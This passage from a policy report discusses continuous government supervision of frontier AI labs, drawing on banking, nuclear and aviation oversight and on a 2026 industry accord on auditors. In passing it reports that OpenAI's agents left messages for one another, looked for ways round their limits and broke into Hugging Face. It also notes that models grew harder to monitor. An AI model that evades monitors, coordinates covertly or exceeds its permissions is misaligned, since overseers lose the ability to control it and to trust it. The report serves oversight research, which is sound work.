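Better agreements could remove some of the remaining limits. METR has persuaded four companies to give up the right to approve an industry-wide report, and it wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and the public. A future agreement could require METR to announce when a company withdraws, or to mark every redaction. These terms would not need a law if the companies accepted them.

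Companies are least likely to accept terms that expose their own decisions to criticism. OpenAI let METR study what its agents had done, but not whether its safeguards were effective or its response was adequate. A supervisor would most need to answer those two questions before deciding whether testing should resume. A lab that expects bad findings can also refuse to take part, and only a law can change that. Legal protection for employees who speak to officials would help too, because an agreement between a lab and an assessor may do little to protect a researcher the lab wants to fire.

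Legal power would matter most once officials had found a problem. AISI can show that monitoring is becoming less reliable, but it has no statutory powers, so each lab decides how to respond. A supervisor could ask every lab which of its safety arguments depend on reading models' reasoning, then require other safeguards wherever that reasoning was no longer reliable enough.

Forcing companies to disclose might also make some information harder to get. The companies told METR about unpublished incidents knowing that it could not fine them and that they could keep the details out of its report. If an official who could stop a launch asked the same questions, the companies might route them through lawyers. A supervisor could demand the underlying records to check the answers, but it would probably hear fewer of the informal explanations that helped METR understand what it read.

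## How would continuous supervision work in practice?

Supervisors would spend most of their time reading a lab's routine reports and asking about anything that looked odd. They would examine a few subjects in depth each year and would rarely need to block a lab's actions. No government supervises a frontier lab this way yet, so these details come from proposals and from how financial firms are supervised.

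One of the most detailed proposals comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) outlines a federal law under which a standing team of examiners would monitor each lab, as the Federal Reserve's teams monitor the largest US banks. ARI has also published a fictional account of a year under this law at a lab called Unicorn AI.

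### Which companies would the law cover?

ARI's law would cover any company that had trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The company's engineers and lawyers could work out whether the law applied, so officials would not have to decide case by case.

This test combines a fact about a model with a fact about a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should rely on facts about the company, such as its annual spending on AI research or computing power. They think training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill with a training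 compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Models of this type also do better when they use more computing power on each question, which a training threshold does not count.

Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. If one model helps discover a more efficient design for the next, it is unclear whether the second should count as a frontier model too. Labs could exploit these ambiguities to stay just below the compute threshold.

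Supporters' best argument for continuous supervision is that some dangers, such as poor protection of secret algorithms or sabotage by an insider, come from a company rather than from any one model. Several of the failures of 2026 were of this kind. OpenAI's weak response to its early alerts and Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner could have caused trouble with almost any capable model.

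Spending also has problems as a trigger. A company could stay below the threshold by spreading its costs across subsidiaries, and a lab that copied other labs' methods cheaply might never reach it. ARI's version is weaker still because a company must meet both the spending and computing thresholds. A lab could spend billions of dollars on efficient models and remain outside the law if none of them used 10²⁶ operations. ARI would have the regulator review the computing threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. It would be simpler to let spending alone trigger supervision and allow officials to designate a lab that spent less if its models turned out to be dangerous.

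### The supervisors' routine

Large banks send their supervisors some reports daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. A lab might report incidents and near misses every week, and submit a monthly list of the models it was training or using internally. ARI would also require quarterly figures on how far the lab had automated its own research, including the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of the results that a person had examined. If either changed materially between reports, the lab would have four business days to report the change. In the Unicorn story, examiners make their own estimates of these figures and compare them with the company's.

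Supervisors could use software to check some data as it arrives. FINRA, a private body that polices US securities dealers, receives reports of all transactions in US securities markets and scans them for signs of manipulation. A lab could send supervisors a running count of the actions its monitors had blocked. But automated feeds work only for standardised data. A count of blocked actions would probably not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another.

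Regular meetings can reveal information that nobody has written down. Bank supervisors ask managers how they became comfortable with a decision, and AI supervisors could ask the same about a launch. They would also ask questions without warning so the lab could not prepare. Unicorn's examiners are at the lab every day, so they would notice if an evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly took two. They would know to ask whether the lab had bought better tools or skipped half the tests.

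In a deep examination, supervisors study one subject for weeks. Bennett expects them to start by reviewing how the lab manages risk, then check the evidence themselves where something seems wrong, perhaps by trying to reproduce a surprising test result. Under ARI's law, an incident report or a whistleblower could also prompt an examination. In horizontal examinations, ARI's specialist teams would test the same risk at every lab. A team that knows only one lab may not realise that the lab's results are unusual.

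Bennett thinks supervisors should be able to see whatever evidence the lab's safety team relies on, including models' written reasoning, logs of their outputs and versions of the models without safeguards. Bennett also thinks training algorithms are unlikely to interest supervisors and are highly sensitive commercially. But Google's accident suggests supervisors would have reason to look at them, since the fault was in how training scored the model.

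### What supervisors would look for in each document

Supervisors would read a safety case in draft, together with the test results and any internal dissent. They would ask which claim the case depends on most and what result would have persuaded the lab not to go ahead. ARI separates the question of whether the lab is following its own safety framework from the question of whether that framework is good enough. An outside auditor might answer the first, but ARI would never let the government delegate the second. Supervisors should look more closely when a score falls just below a danger threshold or a conclusion depends on a single test. In the Unicorn story, the company's own tests place a model just below a cyberattack threshold, but government testers with better tools find that the model has crossed it.

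A deployment plan should tell supervisors what the model can reach, who can extend its use and what would make the lab withdraw it. Supervisors would look more closely if the lab gave the model more users or permissions than the safety case had assumed, or brought forward a launch while tests were unfinished. Unicorn has to give 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. Government testers have 30 of those days to find a problem, and if they find none, the company can proceed. The deadline prevents indefinite delay, but a lab that updates its internal models every few weeks would always be waiting for an approval. Another limitation is that these tests apply to finished models, whereas some of the incidents of 2026 began during training.

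Incident records would have to cover that earlier stage. EU law already requires labs to track and document serious incidents as well as report them. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, this duty is valuable because it helps protect regulators from "unknown unknowns", or dangers they have no information about. Supervisors would also need the log of near misses, with a note of who graded each event and why, so they could see whether the same cause kept recurring and whether repairs had worked. They would have reason to call the lab immediately if a problem returned after a repair, or if the number of entries suddenly fell, since staff may have stopped recording events.

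### How often to check, and how deeply

Supervisors with limited staff have to choose between checking a lab often and checking it carefully. Suppose they check every T days, and each check finds an existing problem with probability p, independently of earlier checks. The problem starts at a random time and lasts until somebody finds it.

On average, the first check comes T/2 days after the problem starts. It takes an average of 1/p checks to find the problem, so the supervisors wait for a further (1/p − 1) intervals of T days. The mean delay is therefore:

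T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

| Type of check | Chance that one check finds the problem | Mean delay | Chance of finding it within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly examination (T = 90) | 50% | 135 days | 8% |
| Weekly review (T = 7) | 10% | About 67 days | 19% |
| Weekly skim (T = 7) | 2% | About 347 days | 4% |

The weekly review halves the delay, but the weekly skim is far worse than a quarterly examination, even though it happens about 13 times as often. A weekly check must find at least 5% of existing problems to match the quarterly examination. Frequent reports are therefore of little use if supervisors only have time to skim them.

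Adding a weekly skim to the quarterly examination can still be useful. Supervisors who did both would find problems after about 99 days on average, compared with 135 for the examination alone. Bennett describes financial supervision as similarly combining constant light monitoring with occasional deep examinations.

Assuming that each check has an independent chance of success makes frequent checks look more effective than they are. If the weekly report has no column for a certain kind of problem, its readers will miss that problem every week. Supervisors should therefore vary what they look at.

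None of these schedules suits a problem that develops quickly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 14 days after the June alert, and even the weekly review would have had only about a one-in-five chance of catching such a problem in time. Labs would need to tell supervisors about serious warnings immediately, and supervisors would need someone available to respond.

### From informal advice to revoking a licence

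Wills would give supervisors a range of responses. From mildest to most severe, they are roughly as follows:

1. Give informal advice, including good practice from other labs.
2. Require a change in how the lab works.
3. Require changes to the model or the system around it.
4. Delay a deployment.
5. Prohibit a deployment, or reverse one that has already happened.
6. Revoke the company's licence.

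Supervisors would usually start near the top of this list, and a lab that was open about its problems could expect gentler treatment. In an emergency, supervisors could go straight to a delay or a ban. Wills also suggests using delays to let safety-critical institutions adapt before a powerful model becomes widely available.

The middle steps, such as a two-week delay, probably matter most. Revoking a licence would damage a large company so much that a lab might not believe the threat over a modest fault, while a short delay is both credible and expensive. Whether a lab can reverse a deployment depends on the kind of deployment. It can withdraw an internal model from its engineers within minutes, but it cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

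The US government had no such range of options in 2026. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 after its launch. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Officials with an established relationship and milder powers might have resolved these concerns before launch.

Wills accepts that discretion could also let supervisors act arbitrarily or leave companies unsure how to comply. ARI would limit the most drastic power by making an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court could uphold the order only if there were substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

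ARI would also require each lab's framework to state when the lab must stop. After the failed cyberattack test, Unicorn's examiners send a findings letter and the company has seven days to respond. It pauses internal use because its published framework requires it to. A halt is easier to defend when officials are holding the company to its own promise. But this also gives labs a reason to promise as little as possible, so the law would need to specify how precise these conditions must be.

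### An invented quarter

Suppose a supervised lab plans to use a new model, Plover, only internally. Plover will help 200 engineers write code, and a person must approve every change it makes. The safety case relies on that approval because the lab's automated monitor is new. In the first week of January, supervisors read the plan and the safety case and ask what would make the lab reconsider. The lab agrees to tell them within four business days if people review less than 90% of Plover's changes.

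The engineers start in week 3. A weekly feed shows that people are reviewing nearly everything, and the supervisors need about an hour to read it.

By week 6 the lab is behind schedule. Managers decide to let Plover run experiments overnight and to make it available to 900 staff the following month. The share of changes that people review falls to 35%, and the lab notifies the supervisors three business days later. If the lab had forgotten, the supervisors would have seen the fall in the feed within a week.

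The supervisors go back to the safety case and see that its main argument no longer holds. They ask what has replaced human approval, and the lab says the automated monitor has. But staff tested the monitor only on tasks lasting about 20 minutes, while the overnight runs last nine hours.

In week 7 the supervisors advise the lab to keep the overnight runs off the internet and to postpone the expansion until it has tested the monitor properly. The lab accepts the first suggestion but rejects the second, which would set its research back by weeks. The supervisors then formally delay the expansion and require the test, while the original 200 engineers carry on working.

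In week 9, staff secretly plant 40 harmful changes in the overnight work, and the monitor catches 31. The lab then lets the monitor read Plover's written reasoning and divides the long runs into shorter ones. In week 12 the monitor catches 38 of 40, a clear improvement, but with so few trials the true rate could be as low as 83%. The supervisors allow an expansion to 400 staff instead of 900, provided people still review one in five overnight changes. They also plan to check in their next horizontal examination whether other labs' safety cases still cite human checks that staff no longer carry out.

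Under California's law, officials might have read about the change afterward in a quarterly summary. Plover might never have appeared in the EU's model reports, because the lab did not put it on the market.

The story assumes that the lab's figures reflect real review, but an engineer who clicks "approve" without reading the code still counts as a reviewer. ARI's filings would have to show whether reviewers had enough time and information to assess the work, and supervisors could check how long engineers spent on each approval.

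### Does frontier AI need this much oversight?

Bennett looked at why banking and nuclear power are supervised so intensively when most industries are not, and identified five considerations that may also apply to frontier AI. These considerations do not prove that this level of supervision is right, because politics may explain some of it, as Bennett acknowledges.

Companies may game fixed rules. Bennett was unsure how far this risk applied to AI, but there is now some evidence that it does. Google and OpenAI both relied on narrow definitions to publish less about certain models. Supervisors can respond by changing their questions, but they can't prevent gaming altogether because they still depend on the lab to collect and organise most of what they read.

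Complexity is a stronger reason to assign staff to one lab. METR had to visit OpenAI three times to get adequate data on a single incident, and an official who already knew the company's systems might have needed only one visit. But some of the complexity comes from the models themselves, which the labs do not fully understand either, and officials would not solve that by spending years at one company.

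The argument that AI changes too quickly for occasional assessments also looks strong after 2026. METR's pilot ended weeks before OpenAI's agents started looking for ways round their limits, and AISI saw models become much harder to monitor within months. But supervisors would have to keep up, because taking three months to review each safety case would be little better than assessing labs occasionally.

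Bennett assumes that the stakes are at least comparable to those in finance and nuclear power. This assumption is the most disputed of the five, since the incidents of 2026 did limited damage and the case depends mainly on what more capable models might do. But the risk does not have to be large to justify the cost. If supervision cost $200 million a year, it would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. People who think such a disaster is practically impossible will still object.

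The small number of firms is the easiest consideration to accept. Bennett counts three to six US companies at the frontier, while Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number at five to ten. By comparison, the United States has 54 nuclear power plants, and the Federal Reserve applies its fullest supervision to eight banking groups. If dangerous models become cheap to build, many more companies would qualify, and Bennett suggests supervising some of them more lightly.

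A common objection is that supervisors would have no agreed measures of AI safety to use. Banks estimate "value at risk", the loss they are unlikely to exceed over a given period, and nuclear engineers estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core, but nobody has an equivalent number for a frontier model.

Bennett replies that this favours supervision, because a legislature can't write a good fixed rule about something nobody knows how to measure. This is right but incomplete. If a law required monitors to catch 95% of planted attacks, labs could comply by choosing easy attacks. Supervisors could check how hard the attacks were.

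But they would also have to decide whether 95% was enough, and two reasonable officials might disagree. Without an agreed measure, a lab can't easily predict their decision or show that it was wrong. ARI proposes that the regulator turn experience into rules. After Unicorn's dispute over cyberattack tests, for example, the regulator sets a minimum method for such tests and applies it to every lab. Supervision would then rely less on personal judgement as the science improved.

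### Hungary's proposal for the EU

Hungary published an informal discussion paper in October proposing something similar for the European Union. According to Bede (2026), a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts could join companies' development and testing of their most advanced models. The team would assess the risks and could slow or stop development of a model it considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, promoted the idea before a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December and argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

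The experts would presumably have to work inside the labs at least some of the time. Unlike the Commission's power to recall a model, their power to stop development would cover the stages before launch, when the incidents of 2026 happened.

An expert who joins the development process and helps a lab design a safeguard might be slow to find fault with it. Bank supervisors leave day-to-day risk management to the bank, partly so that they can judge it. The EU could likewise let the team observe and question developers without contributing to their work.

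Like the UK, the EU would have limited reach over labs in the United States. If the EU made giving the team access a condition of selling AI models in Europe, a lab might provide access only to the models it intended to sell there. An international agreement would help. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Mandatory tests could still be occasional, so Hungary would have to persuade its partners to go much further.

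## How well has it worked for banks, nuclear plants and aircraft?

Closer supervision appears to make banks safer on average. Nuclear plants and airliners also have good safety records, but it is harder to tell how much supervision contributed. All three industries have had serious failures while officials were watching. In some cases officials missed the danger, and in others they saw it but acted too late. The difference matters for AI because a right to read a lab's records helps officials see a problem but does not make them act on it.

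### What bank examiners do

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises the biggest financial firms. In 2014 each firm had a team of about 12 supervisors, plus about nine specialists in particular risks, such as a bank running short of cash. Team members often put the same question to several managers, because inconsistent answers can reveal a problem. The firms send so many reports that the teams read them mainly for changes. This routine monitoring, together with miscellaneous work, took up about 60% of the teams' time, and examinations and other focused inquiries took up the rest.

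When a team finds a weakness, senior colleagues check the conclusion before the bank receives it. The bank usually receives a "matter requiring attention", a confidential finding of a problem it must fix. Serious problems receive a more urgent version. The bank proposes a plan, and the team tracks its progress. If the bank is too slow, supervisors can move to public enforcement, fines or limits on its growth. They also give the bank confidential ratings.

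### Does more attention make banks safer?

Comparing closely supervised banks with other banks would be misleading, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) avoided this problem by using differences between Federal Reserve districts. The United States has 12 of these districts, and Federal Reserve staff in each one supervise the banks based there. The boundaries date from 1913 and no longer reflect where the big banks are. In 2014 the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A bank with $20 billion would have been one of the largest in St Louis but a minor concern for supervisors in New York.

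Time records from 2006 to 2014 showed that the top banks in each district, roughly the largest five, received more than twice as many hours of supervision as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts, then compared how they performed:

- The top banks had 15–25% fewer bad loans, as a share of their lending.
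- A 20% increase in supervisory hours went with a 9–10% fall in the volatility of earnings. That protected a bank about as well as extra capital worth 1.5 to 2 percentage points, or roughly $300–400 million for a bank with $20 billion in assets.
- The top banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

This is good evidence, but it has limits that matter for AI. Bank failures are too rare to use as a measure, so the researchers measured risk indirectly. The comparison left out the very largest banks because they had no close match, yet ARI and others want to copy the way those banks are supervised. The data also could not show which of the supervisors' activities helped. All three researchers worked for the New York Fed, which is a supervisor, though they cite other research that points the same way. One study found that banks with more frequent mandatory examinations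 had lower loan losses, and others suggest that banks took more risk after nearby supervisory offices closed.

In *Bank Supervision*, a review of the wider literature, Hirtle and Kovner conclude that intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, but they find less agreement about what it costs. After the bank failures of 2023, they warned that the apparent "free lunch" might disappear if supervision increased dramatically. Frontier labs would go from almost no supervision to a great deal, so neither the benefit nor the cost can be inferred directly from these studies.

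### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion in assets. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

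SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. The table draws on that review, including the chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Repeated weaknesses in risk management | Rated management satisfactory |
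| 2020 to 2022 | Flaws in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, in three annual examinations | Gave advice, but made no formal finding until November 2022 |
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in SVB's plans for heavy withdrawals | Issued six findings and postponed the next rating |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| From July 2022 | SVB failing its own test of whether it could survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals | Treated the shortfall as "operational" |
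| August 2022 | Deficient governance | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued one finding and planned a downgrade, which was unfinished when SVB failed |

Supervisors relied on a standard measure that made SVB's deposits look stable, although the money belonged to a small, closely connected group of customers who could all leave at once. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had drifted into something like management consulting and needed to concentrate on the core risks. The 31 open findings give that argument some support, since only one concerned interest-rate risk, while about half concerned technology, data and suppliers.

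But the supervisors' failure to act looks worse. By the end of August 2022, SVB's own test showed it was about $18 billion short over 30 days. This apparently broke a regulation, and the Fed's reviewers thought supervisors should have ordered the bank to raise cash immediately. Instead, the bank changed its assumptions in October, which cut the amount it needed by about $13 billion on paper. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to look into it in 2023. Meanwhile, they spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement on the bank's wider problems, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

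The supervisors held back for several reasons. An earlier team had rated SVB satisfactory only months before a larger team took over, and the new team did not want to contradict that rating without more evidence. SVB was also still profitable. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Supervisors had dropped one planned agreement in 2021 because they thought policymakers would not support it. In 2018 the Fed had raised the asset threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that treatment for SVB by at least three years.

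People still dispute which of these causes mattered most. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of a review by the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, they attribute the failure to a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors rather than to deregulation. Senators had already questioned the firm's ties to Randal Quarles, the architect of the 2019 deregulation, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, reports that the preliminary findings reassess three earlier government reviews, so they are better treated as a new interpretation than as new evidence. There is less disagreement about the timing.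 Bowman said supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse, according to *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026).

The Fed has since told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, which might have directed more attention to SVB's bonds and deposits. But examiners should now also ordinarily rely on a bank's internal audit to confirm that it has fixed a problem, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). SVB's internal audit itself needed fixing, so it might not have been a reliable check.

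### Resident inspectors and the hole at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, it expanded the programme so that at least two inspectors would work full-time at each plant. These resident inspectors walk round the site, watch tests and repairs, and read the operator's internal reports of problems.

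No US commercial reactor has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Resident government inspectors may deserve some of the credit, but after the accident the industry also improved its training and control rooms and set up its own inspection body. Every plant received resident inspectors, so there are no plants without them to compare.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid, which was about 17 centimetres thick. At the hole, only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC later estimated that the plant had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over the preceding year.

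In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the resident inspectors had known about two signs of the leak, acid deposits on the lid and air filters clogged with the same material. The inspectors did not realise that these could indicate a serious problem, so they did not fully report the signs to colleagues who might have recognised it. The NRC rated the operator a good performer throughout the years when the corrosion was probably spreading.

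The NRC also failed to act. In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid, the NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator asked to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that they had done so largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown. NRC officials were worried about cracks and did not know about the hole, but an inspection in December would probably have revealed both. The operator had also misled the NRC, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal case over false statements made during the dispute.

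### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators concentrate on approving a design before it enters service. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar approval system for frontier AI, calls the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process remarkably successful. It points out that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, but the long-term record is still excellent. However, the paper's count leaves out 346 people who died on foreign airlines in a type of aircraft that the FAA had approved.

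Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that 39% of respondents to a survey of the Boeing employees who did this work had perceived undue pressure. Boeing had conducted the survey itself. The committee also found that at least four of these employees had known about a 2012 simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control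 software. Boeing considered a delay that long potentially catastrophic, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

The FAA therefore knew too little about MCAS, which Boeing had presented as a small change to an existing system. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's test pilots knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA understood MCAS too poorly to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

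The FAA had much more information after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came 132 days after the first. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other countries had.

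### Where to strengthen a supervisor

| Case | What supervisors failed to see | What they saw but did not act on in time |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | How quickly its customers could leave | Weak plans for withdrawals, and a shortfall in the bank's own test |
| Davis-Besse | The hole, and what the acid deposits meant | A risk of cracks serious enough for staff to draft a shutdown order |
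| 737 MAX | How powerful MCAS had become | A forecast of further crashes |

To prevent disasters, supervisors have to notice dangerous problems and act on them in time. Suppose they notice 60% of these problems and act in time on half of those. They would then prevent 30% of the disasters that would otherwise happen. If better access let them notice 90%, they would prevent 45%. If they still noticed only 60% but acted in time on 90% of those, they would prevent 54%. Most proposals for AI oversight concentrate on access, which makes sense while officials can see so little, but the value of better access depends on whether officials act in time on what they find.

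Slow action would be more dangerous in AI than in banking or nuclear power. Sixteen months passed between the main findings on SVB's liquidity and the bank's collapse, and the corrosion at Davis-Besse took years. OpenAI had only six days between its second alert and the break-in at Hugging Face. An AI supervisor that needed seven months to draft an agreement would be useless in such a case. If agents escaped their limits in a test, the law could automatically suspend that kind of test until the lab had satisfied its supervisors. Officials would then not have to build a case for stopping it, which is where the Fed and the NRC both hesitated, but some of the pauses would be unnecessary.

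Without agreed risk measures, AI supervisors would find it even harder to act. The NRC could quantify its near miss, and the FAA could forecast crashes, because both had decades of data on how equipment fails. *Certified Safe* lists the difficulty of specifying complete requirements for a safe model and designing reliable tests for them among the main obstacles to approving AI in the same way. But SVB's supervisors still waited even though the bank clearly fell short on an agreed test. The bank also improved its result by changing the assumptions, much as a lab could lower a risk score by changing how it counts refusals. AI supervisors would need to know when a lab had changed its method and to see the result under the old one.

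Davis-Besse shows that having inspectors on site is not enough, because the inspectors there lacked the specialist knowledge to interpret what they saw. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when its leaders did not understand what its responders had already found. Officials assigned to a lab would need an easy way to report odd observations to specialists who had seen something similar elsewhere.

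The MAX case suggests that regulators should reopen an approval whenever the approved product changes. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and made it illegal to interfere with company employees who do the agency's work. AI supervisors would also depend on tests run by a lab's own staff. A new aircraft takes years to develop, but a model's permissions can change in an afternoon, so labs would have to report changes faster than aircraft manufacturers do.

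Five or ten labs are too few to repeat Hirtle and colleagues' study. But governments could test the supervisors directly by giving a team the records of a past incident, with the outcome removed and irrelevant files mixed in, to see whether the team noticed the problem and what it would have done.

### Could supervision give false assurance?

A supervisor's presence may persuade people that a company is safer than it is. SVB's customers knew that the Fed supervised their bank, but not that the Fed considered its board ineffective. Such findings are normally confidential, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explains that the Fed published these only because of the exceptional circumstances. The Fed may have been falsely reassured too, since in 2022 its head office rated the San Francisco team's supervision of large banks "Strong". Foreign aviation authorities had relied heavily on the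 FAA's approval of the MAX.

False assurance can do damage if it changes how people behave. Suppose ten of 100 AI models have a dangerous flaw, and supervisors who prevent 30% of disasters stop three of the ten. If customers then trust the remaining models more and give them more access to their systems, the seven flawed ones can do more harm. If harm rises in proportion to use, total harm would be greater than without supervision once use had grown by more than about 43%.

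Supervision alone seems unlikely to cause such a large increase, since customers mostly choose models for what they can do. Without supervisors, people might be just as reassured by a long system card that nobody had checked. The objection is therefore stronger against secretive supervision than against supervision in general.

Supervisors could publish what they have examined at each lab, what they have not, and how many serious findings remain open. Bank supervisors have a special reason for secrecy, because news of a bad rating could start a run on a healthy bank. AI labs have no depositors to start a run, although some findings would have to stay private because they would help attackers. The law could also forbid labs from advertising that they are supervised or treating the lack of an objection as official approval.

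## Could auditors hired by the labs do the job?

Auditors could do much of a government supervisor's detailed checking, and they might do some of it better. But a lab that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one, and an auditor has no power to stop a launch. In one experiment, auditors of Indian factories reported far more honestly once the factories no longer chose or paid them. Six AI companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but the companies will choose and pay those auditors themselves.

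### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of the six companies signed a two-page accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

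1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company responds.

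The controls apply during both training and deployment, so they cover the stages at which the incidents of 2026 occurred. The accord gave no dates, but the companies and the Super Intelligence Force agreed on some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
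| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for introducing technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for those safeguards into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet to check that the company is complying |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire them a month before they need any internal standards, so at first an auditor may have little more than a roadmap to check. The companies are explicitly required to announce only the roadmap, so the public may not learn whom each company has hired.

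All of this is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. It is hard, but METR's work at OpenAI suggests that outsiders can learn a lot with enough data and several visits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start, and its text allows for the measures to become law eventually, though Trump still opposes federal legislation.

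The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to send them to the government. That may be enough when directors are willing to overrule managers. But Duball writes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. An auditor could repeat such a warning with more authority, but the company would still decide whether to act on it.

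The companies can also choose their auditors quite freely. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope that left out the main risks. Customers could easily mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like it, but the gaps are plain from the accord's terms.

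Under the accord, auditors also check only whether a company's controls are working. A lab could choose weak controls that work as designed and still receive a good report.

### The bills in Congress

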